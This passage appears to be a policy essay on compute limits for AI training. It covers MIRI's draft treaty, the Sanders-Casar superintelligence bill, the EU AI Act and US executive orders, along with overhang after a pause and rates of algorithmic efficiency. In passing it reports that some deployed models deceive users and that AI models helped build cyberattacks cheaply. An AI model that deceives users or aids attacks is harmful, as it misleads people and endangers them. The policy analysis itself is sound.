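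Limits could also protect established AI companies. Under a freeze, they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers could not legally train competing ones. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that a numerical limit is at least fairer than licensing, which tends to favour incumbents over startups. MIRI's draft would combine the two by letting officials decide which projects could exceed the limit.

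Alexander thinks the greater danger to liberty is the race itself, which could leave one company, or a government that takes it over, with enormous power. Plan A would set a common ceiling on capabilities, raise it gradually and require companies to publish their research. Plan A predicts that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

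But after 2030, Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alexander acknowledges that a less idealistic government might adopt this ban without the measures that spread power more widely. This is a serious weakness, because the plan's protection against tyranny depends on governments accepting the parts that limit their own control.

### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

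While a limit holds back training, engineers may keep improving chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. This stored-up capacity is often called an overhang. When the limit ends, a developer could use all of it in a single training run, skipping the intermediate models that might have warned people of problems.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on what continues during it. For a three-year pause, the table assumes yearly gains of fivefold from more computation and threefold from better methods, and uses Alexander's figure for falling prices. It compares the first training run after the pause with the last one before it, counting better methods as extra computation.

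| What continues for three years | Effective increase in the first run |
|---|---|
| Growth in available computation and better methods | 3,400 times |
| Cheaper computing and better methods, with a fixed training budget | 79 times |
| Better methods only | 27 times |
| Cheaper computing only, with a fixed training budget | 2.9 times |

The top row probably overstates the jump under a strict limit, because companies that could not train larger models would buy fewer chips, though they would still buy some to serve customers. Methods would also improve more slowly without large experiments. MIRI's restrictions on chip design and algorithmic research would reduce the jump further, so the parts of its plan that intrude most on researchers also offer the most protection against an overhang.

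Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they raised it tenfold every six months, even a 3,400-fold increase would take about 21 months, and they could stop if a new model looked dangerous. A collapse of the agreement would give them no such control. It could also start a closer race than before, because slower developers would have had time to catch up with the leaders under the limit.

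Even in the worst case, the first run after the pause would be no larger than developers would have reached by that date without the pause. A pause would therefore not make dangerous AI arrive sooner unless it led researchers to find efficient methods they would otherwise have missed. It could make progress more abrupt, but safety researchers would have had three more years to prepare.

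## Which quantity the limit should measure

Every policy described so far, except leaving computing power unregulated, needs a quantity that officials can check. Lawmakers could choose the number of operations used to train one model, the speed of a cluster, the number of chips, their memory, the bandwidth between machines or the electricity a site draws. American and European legal texts already use several of these, and the choice can determine whether a rule covers a particular building.

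A company might have a cluster of 1,024 H100s in one hall, in 128 servers, on a network that carries 400 gigabits per second. The chips have a combined rated speed of about 10^18 FLOP/s and about 82 terabytes of memory. With their servers and network equipment, they draw roughly 1.4 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, they perform 10^24 operations in 29 days, 10^25 in 286 days and 10^26 in just under eight years. The cluster is 64 times MIRI's limit and about a hundredth the size of the clusters Meta built for Llama 4.

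### Counting the operations in a training run

Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more computation are usually more capable, so total training computation is the closest measure of what worries lawmakers. It does not account for the quality of the methods and data, or for the computation a model uses to answer questions. It also does not cover a company that owns 100,000 chips but has not yet started a training run.

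The main difficulty is that only the developer knows how many operations the training took. An inspector who has the finished weights can count them, but also needs to know how many tokens of text the developer used. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 110 billion weights takes 9.9 x 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens and about 10.6 x 10^24 on 16 trillion. Only the second total exceeds a limit of 10^25, and an inspector could not tell from the weights which total was the true one.

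A model's total number of weights can be a misleading guide to how much computation its training took. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its developer reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 x 10^24 operations. Multiplying by all the weights instead would give a total 18 times too high.

An inspector can work out from a company's hardware the maximum number of operations it could have performed. The 1,024 chips would need at least 114 days to perform 10^25 operations, even with no delays in receiving data. After that, the inspector needs the company's logs to tell whether the chips were used that year to train one large model, train twenty small ones or serve customers.

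The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, measures the total computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if that total exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates of the total based either on the hardware and its running time or on the numbers of weights and training tokens.

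The Act is meant for supervision and permits training runs of any size. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its total training compute suggests, and the Commission can bring a smaller model under the same duties if it seems capable enough. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

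Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar chose almost the same number for a much harsher rule. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on advanced AI, which an official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

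During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the head of the department would adjust the threshold every year. Because the bill covers changes to any system above the threshold, even slight fine-tuning of GPT-4, which took about 2 x 10^25 operations to train, would be illegal. MIRI's draft has a lower training limit but would allow modifications of up to 10^23 operations.

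The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence does not depend on computing power. It covers AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Officials could probably confirm that a system fits this definition only after someone had built it, so the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Read broadly, the ban on deception would cover many models already in use, since some of them deceive users. A limit on the number of operations is a cruder test, but developers can more easily tell what it allows.

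Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, and companies could face what ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls a "corporate death penalty".

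The same summary extends the penalties to attempts, which matters for a limit on training totals. A model trained on the 1,024 chips would not count as an advanced system until day 286. If attempts are a crime, the company could break the law on the first day by starting a run it intended to take past 10^25, but prosecutors would have to prove that intention from the company's own plans.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Casar introduced the House bill (H.R. 10538) the next day, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had become law by December. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the proposal as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

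That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Their prospects will improve somewhat, because Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after November's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump could veto this one. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

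Members of Congress also disagree on the number. The proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply its federal testing program only to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, though officials could propose a different definition. At 40% utilisation, the 1,024 chips would need almost eight years to train such a system.

### Measuring the cluster instead

On the day the chips arrive, an inspector can work out a cluster's speed from an inventory and the manufacturer's data sheets. Officials can therefore use a cluster threshold to prevent a forbidden training run. With a training threshold, they have to either rely on the developer to announce the run or look for evidence of it afterwards.

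A cluster's speed shows only how quickly its owner could train a model. The total amount of training also depends on how long the cluster runs, so a small cluster that works on one model for three years can do more training than a much larger one that runs for a week.

Executive Order 14110 used both kinds of threshold. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it required companies to report any cluster that met three conditions:

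- the machines were together in a single data center;
- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines;
- they had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

Owners had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, but the order limited neither. Its purpose was to let the government know who could build the most powerful models. President Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

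In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn this into quarterly reporting on large training runs and clusters, including any that companies planned for the next six months. The draft kept the 10^20 figure but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second, and it no longer required the machines to be in one data center. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the rule never took effect. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress also used the 10^20 figure in defining a "covered data center" as a set of machines in the same place.

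A limit on the number of chips is simpler to check than a limit on speed, because sellers keep records and chips have serial numbers. But chips differ so much in speed that an owner could stay under a limit of 1,000 chips and still gain computing power with every upgrade. An Nvidia A100 from 2020 has less than a third of the H100's speed, and newer chips are faster than both. Counting chips is more useful as a step in checking a limit on speed.

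Memory determines how large a model a group of chips can hold, and an inspector can find it on the same data sheets. It is a better guide to how well a cluster can run models than to how fast it can train them. Nvidia's H20 chip, which it designed to comply with American export rules on China, has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100, but performs only 148 trillion operations per second. Fourteen H20s exceed the memory limit in MIRI's definition of a covered cluster, although together they are about as fast as two H100s. A limit on memory alone would therefore burden people who only run models more than people who train them.

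### Bandwidth between machines

Chips spread across separate offices have the same total speed as they would in one hall, but ordinary training methods cannot use them together. An inspector can use the bandwidth between machines to decide which machines' speeds to add up. Bandwidth is less useful as the limit itself, because a very fast link between two small machines is harmless.

The unit also causes trouble. Servers with eight H100s commonly have a 400-gigabit network adapter for each chip, or 3,200 gigabits per second altogether. An owner could replace each adapter with two 200-gigabit ones and exchange just as much data. If officials measured single links, the network would then be too slow for the Commerce Department's draft to apply. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether its 100 gigabits per second referred to a link, a chip or a whole machine. MIRI's draft avoids this problem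 by counting the total bandwidth between machines. (American export rules have at times also limited the bandwidth of individual chips.)

Checking bandwidth requires someone inside the building to examine the cables, adapters and switch settings. An owner can lower the speed in software before an inspection and raise it afterwards, so a single visit proves little unless the hardware itself is too slow to exceed the limit.

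### Electricity and cost

Outsiders can measure electrical power more easily than any of the other quantities. A utility knows how much a site draws, and the owner usually has to request a large connection years in advance. But power does not show what the owner is doing, since a cryptocurrency mine or a factory can draw as much as an AI data center. A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more computing with each generation of chips, because chips become more efficient. Nvidia's GB200 systems do about twice as many 16-bit operations per watt as the H100s in the example.

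Sanders used power as a test in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the Senate on 25 March (S. 4214). It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI, and preventing new data centers from raising electricity bills. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill's findings quote predictions of mass unemployment as well as warnings about human extinction.

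A site counts as an AI data center if its maximum load is over 20 megawatts and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid. The rack and cooling conditions help separate AI sites from ordinary data centers, where most racks draw less than 10 kilowatts.

The power test leaves room for a good deal of training. A site just under 20 megawatts could hold about 14,600 H100s, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 20 days. But the bill also covers any site, whatever its power draw, where someone develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. An official could argue that this includes a site with the 1,024 chips, even though they draw only a fourteenth of the 20 megawatts.

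Owners of existing data centers could not upgrade them, but the bill does not restrict how they use the chips they already have. A company with 100,000 chips could keep training larger models, while a university could not build a new 25-megawatt site with liquid cooling. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, noise, wages and other matters, but the bill does not require them to include the number or speed of the chips. The moratorium would slow the growth of total American computing power but do little to stop a dangerous training run in the next year or two.

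To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and network equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was expected to introduce a companion bill in the House (H.R. 9442). The moratorium had not become law by December 2026.

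Another bill uses money as its measure. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing used to train it would cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill was still in committee in late November.

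Accountants can check a spending threshold from invoices without understanding the model. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, $100 million buys about 7 x 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. The same sum buys more each year as computing gets cheaper, so the threshold in operations rises without any decision by Congress. The revenue test also leaves out any model that a company uses only internally, however powerful it is.

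### Which rules would catch the 1,024 chips

The table assumes that the company works on a single model and that a cloud provider would charge $2 per H100-hour.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Main threshold | Result for the 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^20 operations per second | Not covered, at 1% of the threshold |
| Commerce Department draft, never in force | 10^20 operations per second | Not covered, at 1% of the threshold |
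| EU AI Act, in force | More than 10^25 training operations | Covers the model after 286 days, if the company offers it in the EU |
| Sanders-Casar bill, in committee | At least 10^25 training operations | Covers the model after 286 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, not law | More than 10^26 training operations | Covers the model after almost eight years |
| Data-center moratorium, in committee | 20 megawatts, or AI "at scale" | Fails the power test; "at scale" is open to argument |
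| AI Kill Switch Act, in committee | $100 million of training, plus revenue | Not covered; 286 days would cost about $14 million |
| MIRI draft, a proposal | 16 H100-equivalents | Covered before any training |

Only MIRI's definition would clearly lead to an on-site inspection before training began. The two rules with a threshold of 10^25 operations would apply only if the company trained a single model for more than nine months. If it trained two models in that time, each would use about 5 x 10^24 operations, and neither rule would cover them.

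The limits in the executive order and the Commerce Department's draft were so high that they covered only the largest clusters. That was reasonable for rules meant to show the government who was working at the frontier. But a ban with limits that high would have a serious gap if much smaller clusters could train dangerous models.

Since each measure misses something important, a government would probably need several. It could use electrical power to find large sites, chip records to check what was inside them, and speed and bandwidth to decide which clusters needed supervision. It could then use the developer's logs to enforce a limit on each training run at those sites. MIRI's draft combines thresholds in roughly this way. A reporting rule can use fewer measures, because a mistake would leave the government with less information but would not let anyone train a forbidden model.

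### Where a cluster or a training run ends

Suppose a company puts 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings, giving each building about 6 x 10^19 FLOP/s. Under the executive order, the company could have argued that these were two data centers, both below the threshold. Under the Commerce Department's draft, a fast enough link between the buildings would have made them one cluster of 1.2 x 10^20 FLOP/s.

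The moratorium bill counts adjacent or connected sites as one if the same company owns, operates or controls them, even when several tenants share the space. A company therefore could not avoid the rule by giving each building to a different subsidiary. But two unrelated landlords with neighbouring sites could each stay below 20 megawatts and rent all their chips to the same customer.

Training runs are even harder to separate. A developer might use 9 x 10^24 operations for the first stage of training and another 2 x 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The model exceeds 10^25 only if both stages count. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data if done before release. California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

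Reinforcement learning further complicates the count because the chips spend much of their time running the model as it attempts tasks. A developer who counted only the operations used to update the weights could report a much lower total. Distillation has a similar effect, because the small model's total normally excludes the operations used to train the larger model it learns from.

Lawmakers also have to decide which chips to include. Six of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards together have about the same rated speed as one H100 at 16 bits, in the mode developers normally use for training. A rule that counts all fast chips would therefore cover a large games studio. The executive order did not define an AI chip, but counted a cluster's capacity "for training AI". The export ban in the moratorium bill covers all semiconductors and computers, but only if the buyer wants them for an AI data center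 or for training or deploying models at scale. Chip designers cannot evade a definition based on use, but it requires sellers to know what their customers will do.

### How the number format changes the count

Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and they can also skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that sparsity allows in ideal conditions, so the same facility can have several rated speeds.

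| What counts as an operation | Speed of the 1,024 H100s | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 7 x 10^16 | 1.5 million |
| 16-bit | 1.0 x 10^18 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 x 10^18 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.1 x 10^18 | 25,000 |

The executive order based its reporting threshold on theoretical maximum performance but didn't specify a number format, so an owner with 30,000 H100s could have argued either that they had to be reported or that they didn't. The Commerce Department's draft excluded sparsity from the calculation, which roughly doubled the number of chips a company could have before it had to report them.

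The total number of operations needed to train a given model on a given amount of text is about the same in any number format, but chips finish sooner with fewer bits. At the same utilisation, the 1,024 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 143 days with 8-bit numbers, instead of 286 with 16-bit numbers. A rule that converted everything to 16-bit equivalents would count each 8-bit operation as half, so a developer could do twice as many operations under the same limit. MIRI's draft prevents this by using the raw or converted count, whichever is higher.

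The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained a model using integer operations could claim that most of the work did not count. The executive order and the Sanders-Casar bill prevent this by counting integer operations too.

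## How high the limit should be and how long it would hold

Once lawmakers have decided what to measure, they have to set the limit. A limit on computing power makes sense only if more computing power means stronger AI. That is roughly true of models built at the same time with similar methods, but much less true over several years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A limit that is safe when it takes effect can therefore become far too high.

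### Computation and ability

The best evidence for the link comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate the operations used in training to how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Companies fit such a formula to small experiments and use it to estimate how a much larger model will perform before they pay for it. Test scores follow a similar pattern, which Anson Ho and colleagues expressed in 2025 as

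score = k x log(training operations) + b

Here b reflects the quality of a model's methods and data. With logarithms to base 10, k is the number of points the model gains from ten times as much computation if b stays the same. But Aaron Scher, an author of MIRI's draft agreement, points out in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the researchers estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family.

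MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why these formulas cannot show how much computation is dangerous. Skill at predicting text means little until someone connects it to real abilities, and the available tests often fail to match real work. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI concludes that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI system that could do AI research on its own. It still prefers to limit operations because a developer can calculate the total before training starts and is therefore unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

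Computing power is a good guide to which projects could produce one of the strongest models of the day, but it doesn't reliably predict how dangerous such a model would be. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build a dangerous model, so any limit is an attempt to stay safely below an unknown threshold.

### What loosens the link

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same computation to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from this comparison that the training computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

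Better data probably explains much of the gain. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web text, but they now filter it heavily and add artificial examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. Epoch AI thinks data may matter more than new algorithms, though it isn't sure the figures support this.

Distillation can save even more computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of the training computation. MIRI would let people keep using today's best models, which could help small projects catch up. But while distillation lets developers copy existing abilities with less computation, by itself it does not produce abilities beyond those of the stronger model.

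Post-training has similar effects. According to a 2023 study that Epoch AI cites, a single improvement in post-training usually helped as much as increasing training computation 5 to 30 times. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the computation.

Higher running costs offset some of these savings in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the computation to train and scored higher. But it writes so much more text while reasoning that its answers cost more to produce. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic misuse, because the sums are small. He cites a paper in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic of his analysis replied that running costs do matter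 for the hardest work that today's models can usefully do. A training threshold does not account for these costs, but a cluster threshold at least limits how much computation an unmonitored owner can use to produce answers.

### How fast the computation needed is falling

Researchers combine many of these effects into one figure for algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the training computation needed for a given ability falls each year. MIRI's draft relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found a factor of three. Later estimates are mostly higher, and all of them are very uncertain.

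| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | The first large training run, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 | Mostly the first large run |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |
| Scher, median | 16 | See below | Models from 2023–2025, with some post-training gains |
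| Scher, weighted average | About 60 | See below | The same models |

Scher grouped models by their score on an index that averages ten tests. For each score level, he found the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the lowest amount of computation fell. The median decrease across 12 levels was a factor of 16 a year. When he gave more weight to the levels with better data, the average was a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60.

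The weighted average is higher than the median mainly because of a single level, where the record fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the average would be about 25, so the median is more trustworthy. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

His critic agreed that a factor of three is too low for this kind of progress, but thought the method exaggerates the progress because developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests, test questions leak into training data, and newer models do more of their work after training.

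Several sources still give lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. These measure different things, so they agree less than they seem to. One is Epoch AI's figure for training, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling price of running open models.

Scher's figures estimate how soon someone can match an existing model with less computation. Someone catching up can learn from the leader's output and already knows that the goal is achievable. Nobody has that help when building a model stronger than all existing ones. The rates of 16 and 60 are therefore useful for estimating how soon a small project could match today's best models, but they may greatly overstate how quickly it could reach superintelligence.

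### Ways to choose a height

A government could set the limit at the largest scale that developers have already used without disaster. That limit would be at least 5 x 10^26 operations, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. MIRI sets its limit far lower because better methods will make runs of the same size more dangerous, and because today's strongest models may already be close to dangerous. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. There are also signs that AI is speeding up AI research inside those companies.

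Another approach is to set the limit high enough that it affects few ordinary people. MIRI put its monitoring threshold at 10^22 operations partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake, and few individuals own as many chips as its cluster limit allows. This is a reason not to set a lower limit, but it does not show that the limit is safe, because what people own has nothing to do with how much computation is dangerous.

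A government could also weigh the harm from setting the limit too low against the harm from setting it too high. MIRI compares AI developers to someone driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, and argues that the driver should brake hard. The analogy is a reason to slow down, but it doesn't help a government decide how high the limit should be.

If every tenfold increase in the limit adds the same amount to the chance of catastrophe, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations improves safety as much as lowering it from 10^24 to 10^23. But each further cut affects many more laboratories and firms, because very few companies can pay for 10^26 operations, whereas a run of 10^24 costs around a million dollars. The government should stop lowering the limit when the next cut would do more harm than the added safety is worth. Someone who considers extinction likely would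 choose a much lower limit than someone who considers it unlikely.

A limit can also be too low to enforce. A commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks 10^20 operations might be enough to build superintelligence. One H100 can perform that many in little more than a day. The commenter argues that no government could enforce such a low limit, so a plan should not depend on enforcing it. This is a good argument against lowering a limit to cover every conceivable danger, because a limit is useful only if building a dangerous system takes enough computing power for inspectors to police.

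The right limit also depends on the goal. People who worry about job losses may want to prevent any model stronger than those that already exist. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and would probably accept somewhat stronger models if it knew they were safe. It recommends staying below the current frontier because it does not know how much stronger models could safely get.

### MIRI's reasons for its two numbers

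The training limit of 10^24 operations is below the totals for some capable 2025 models that MIRI considers safe, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 x 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 x 10^24. It is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and neither of those bans training above the threshold.

MIRI calls its choice of limits a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 operations are too few to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. It is also betting that, even after some illegal research, nobody could train one with 10^22 operations, the level below which the agreement would require no monitoring.

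MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after it wrote the proposal. If training efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Much of the safety margin could therefore be gone before the agreement began.

Simple division links the cluster limit to the training limit:

chips = training limit / (useful operations per chip per year x years)

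On MIRI's assumptions, an H100 performs about 3.1 x 10^22 useful operations a year, so 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24. If governments allowed training runs of 10^25 operations and still wanted a run of that size to take two years, they could permit 160 chips. With a limit of 10^26, they could permit 1,600.

MIRI notes that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it. It concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips, and that higher limits would be easier to enforce. It gave ease of monitoring little weight when it set the training limits, but Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 chips for the cluster limit partly because a lower number would be even harder to enforce.

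### Whether 64 chips would be safe enough

One reader of the draft objected that a limit of 16 chips is too strict. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, those chips would need almost 2,000 years to complete a run of 5 x 10^26 operations. Runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe, so the reader would allow any cluster that would need at least 50 years or so to complete one. If training methods became ten times more efficient in the meantime, that would permit about 64 H100s.

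A member of the MIRI team replied that the disagreement is mostly about how much total computation to allow for training, since MIRI would set the limit at 10^24 operations, not 5 x 10^26. The team member also recommended assuming that chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly double their speed. At that speed, 64 chips would reach MIRI's training limit in six months. With the reader's tenfold improvement, they would match Grok 4's training run in 25 years instead of 50.

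The weakest part of the objection is its assumption that methods will improve only tenfold. If methods improve threefold a year, that takes about two years. If a ban on research kept the total improvement to tenfold for several decades, a limit of 64 chips would be reasonable for someone who considers models like Grok 4 safe. That limit would also spare laboratories that own between 17 and 64 chips from inspection.

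If research continues freely, a limit of either 16 or 64 chips would not hold for long. Someone with 64 chips could match a given model about 15 months sooner than someone with 16 if methods become three times as efficient each year, and only four months sooner if they become 60 times as efficient. The choice between the two limits therefore matters less than how fast methods improve.

### How long the training limit would hold

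MIRI's training limit is 500 times smaller than the estimated total for Grok 4. If efficiency improves by a steady factor, the time until a run at the limit could match Grok 4 is

years = log(500) / log(yearly factor)

The last two columns of the table show what would happen if a ban on research slowed progress. If the ban cut the rate of progress by half, researchers would need two years to make the gains they now make in one. If it cut the rate by 80%, they would need five years.

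| Yearly factor | Source | Years with no ban | Ban blocks half | Ban blocks 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7 | 11 | 28 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 2.2 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

If no ban were in force, the gap would close around January 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2031 at the slowest, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

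Comparing the limit with Grok 4 may overstate how long it would hold, because Grok 4 took an unusually large amount of computation for its ability. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month later with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the computation. The gap between the limit and GPT-5 is only 100-fold, and would close in 4.2 years at a factor of three a year, or 1.1 years at a factor of 60.

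On Scher's index, most of the gap had closed earlier. Grok 4 scored above 65 in July 2025. By the end of September, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had passed the same mark with an estimated 3.8 x 10^24 operations, about 130 times fewer than Grok 4. Scher predicted that by September 2026, the most efficient model at that level would need about 1.9 x 10^23 operations, and his critic forecast 3 x 10^23, both well below MIRI's limit.

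These scores do not prove that the smaller model is as strong as Grok 4 in every way. Its developers may have trained it to do well on such tests, or used stronger models to help train it. But the scores give good reason to doubt that a limit of 10^24 would keep new models far behind those of 2025. The limit would mainly help by preventing much stronger models, and no one has measured how far ahead of the 2025 models those would be.

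### What a ban on research could and could not do

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. For the 500-fold gap to last 30 years, efficiency could improve by no more than 23% a year. A ban would have to block about 81% of progress if efficiency normally triples each year, and about 95% if it normally improves 60-fold. That would be very hard for a ban on ideas to achieve, especially since companies would still have unpublished methods from before the ban.

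The steady rates in the table also don't show sudden advances. Another advance that cut the computing power needed by as much as the transformer did, roughly sevenfold, would reduce a 500-fold gap to about 70-fold.

If the inspectors MIRI proposes kept unapproved methods out of supervised training runs, new methods would be dangerous mainly when used by people with undeclared chips. An effective ban on unapproved methods would also make the limit easier to set, because once methods and data stopped changing, scaling laws might predict a model's abilities well enough for governments to replace MIRI's guess with a better number.

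### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer held to the limit might not get their full benefit. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared modern transformers with an older type of network called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

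If a future invention followed the same pattern, its benefit would be about 13 times smaller at MIRI's limit than at Grok 4's scale. For example, an idea that made training 40 times as efficient at Grok 4's scale would make it only three times as efficient at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations.

This suggests that the past rate of progress came partly from growing training runs, and that progress would slow if the runs stopped growing. Researchers confined to small experiments would also find it harder to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Early work on reasoning models, for example, would probably have seemed a waste of time with a network as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

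The evidence for this effect is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 assumes that the trend continues across a 100,000-fold increase. A run of 10^24 operations is also large enough to benefit from most of the improvements developers have already found. Gains from better data may not need growing training runs. Epoch AI observes that models recently improved a good deal in a year when training computation grew little, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

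### Lowering the limit over time

Because no fixed limit stays safe, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to update it. The Sanders-Casar bill and Miotti's treaty both provide for yearly reviews, which may be too slow. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the limit would be three times too high just before each review, and if it improves 60-fold, 60 times too high. To keep the error within a factor of three, officials would have to lower the limit about every five months if efficiency improves 16-fold a year, and about every three months at 60-fold.

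Governments could instead agree on a schedule in advance, for instance by dividing the limit by three each year. Owners could then plan for the cuts, and no country could block them by withholding consent. But if the limit actually needed to be divided by 16 each year, it would be 28 times too high after two years. If progress stopped, the schedule would keep taking computers away from people for no reason.

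MIRI's draft relies instead on tests of models from supervised training runs. This avoids having to guess the rate, but the tests could miss the most important cases. Supervised developers may use only approved methods, so testing their models would show little about what someone could do in secret with better methods. Officials would have to learn about those from intelligence work or informants.

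Under any of these rules, a falling limit would eventually reach ordinary computers. Sixteen H100s are about as fast as 96 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards. If governments cut the cluster limit as fast as efficiency improved, it would fall to a single card after 4.2 years if efficiency improved by a factor of three a year, 2.5 years at six, 1.6 years at 16 and 1.1 years at 60. By then the training limit would have dropped to about 10^22 operations, which MIRI's draft now allows without permission. Faster gaming cards would bring the date forward.

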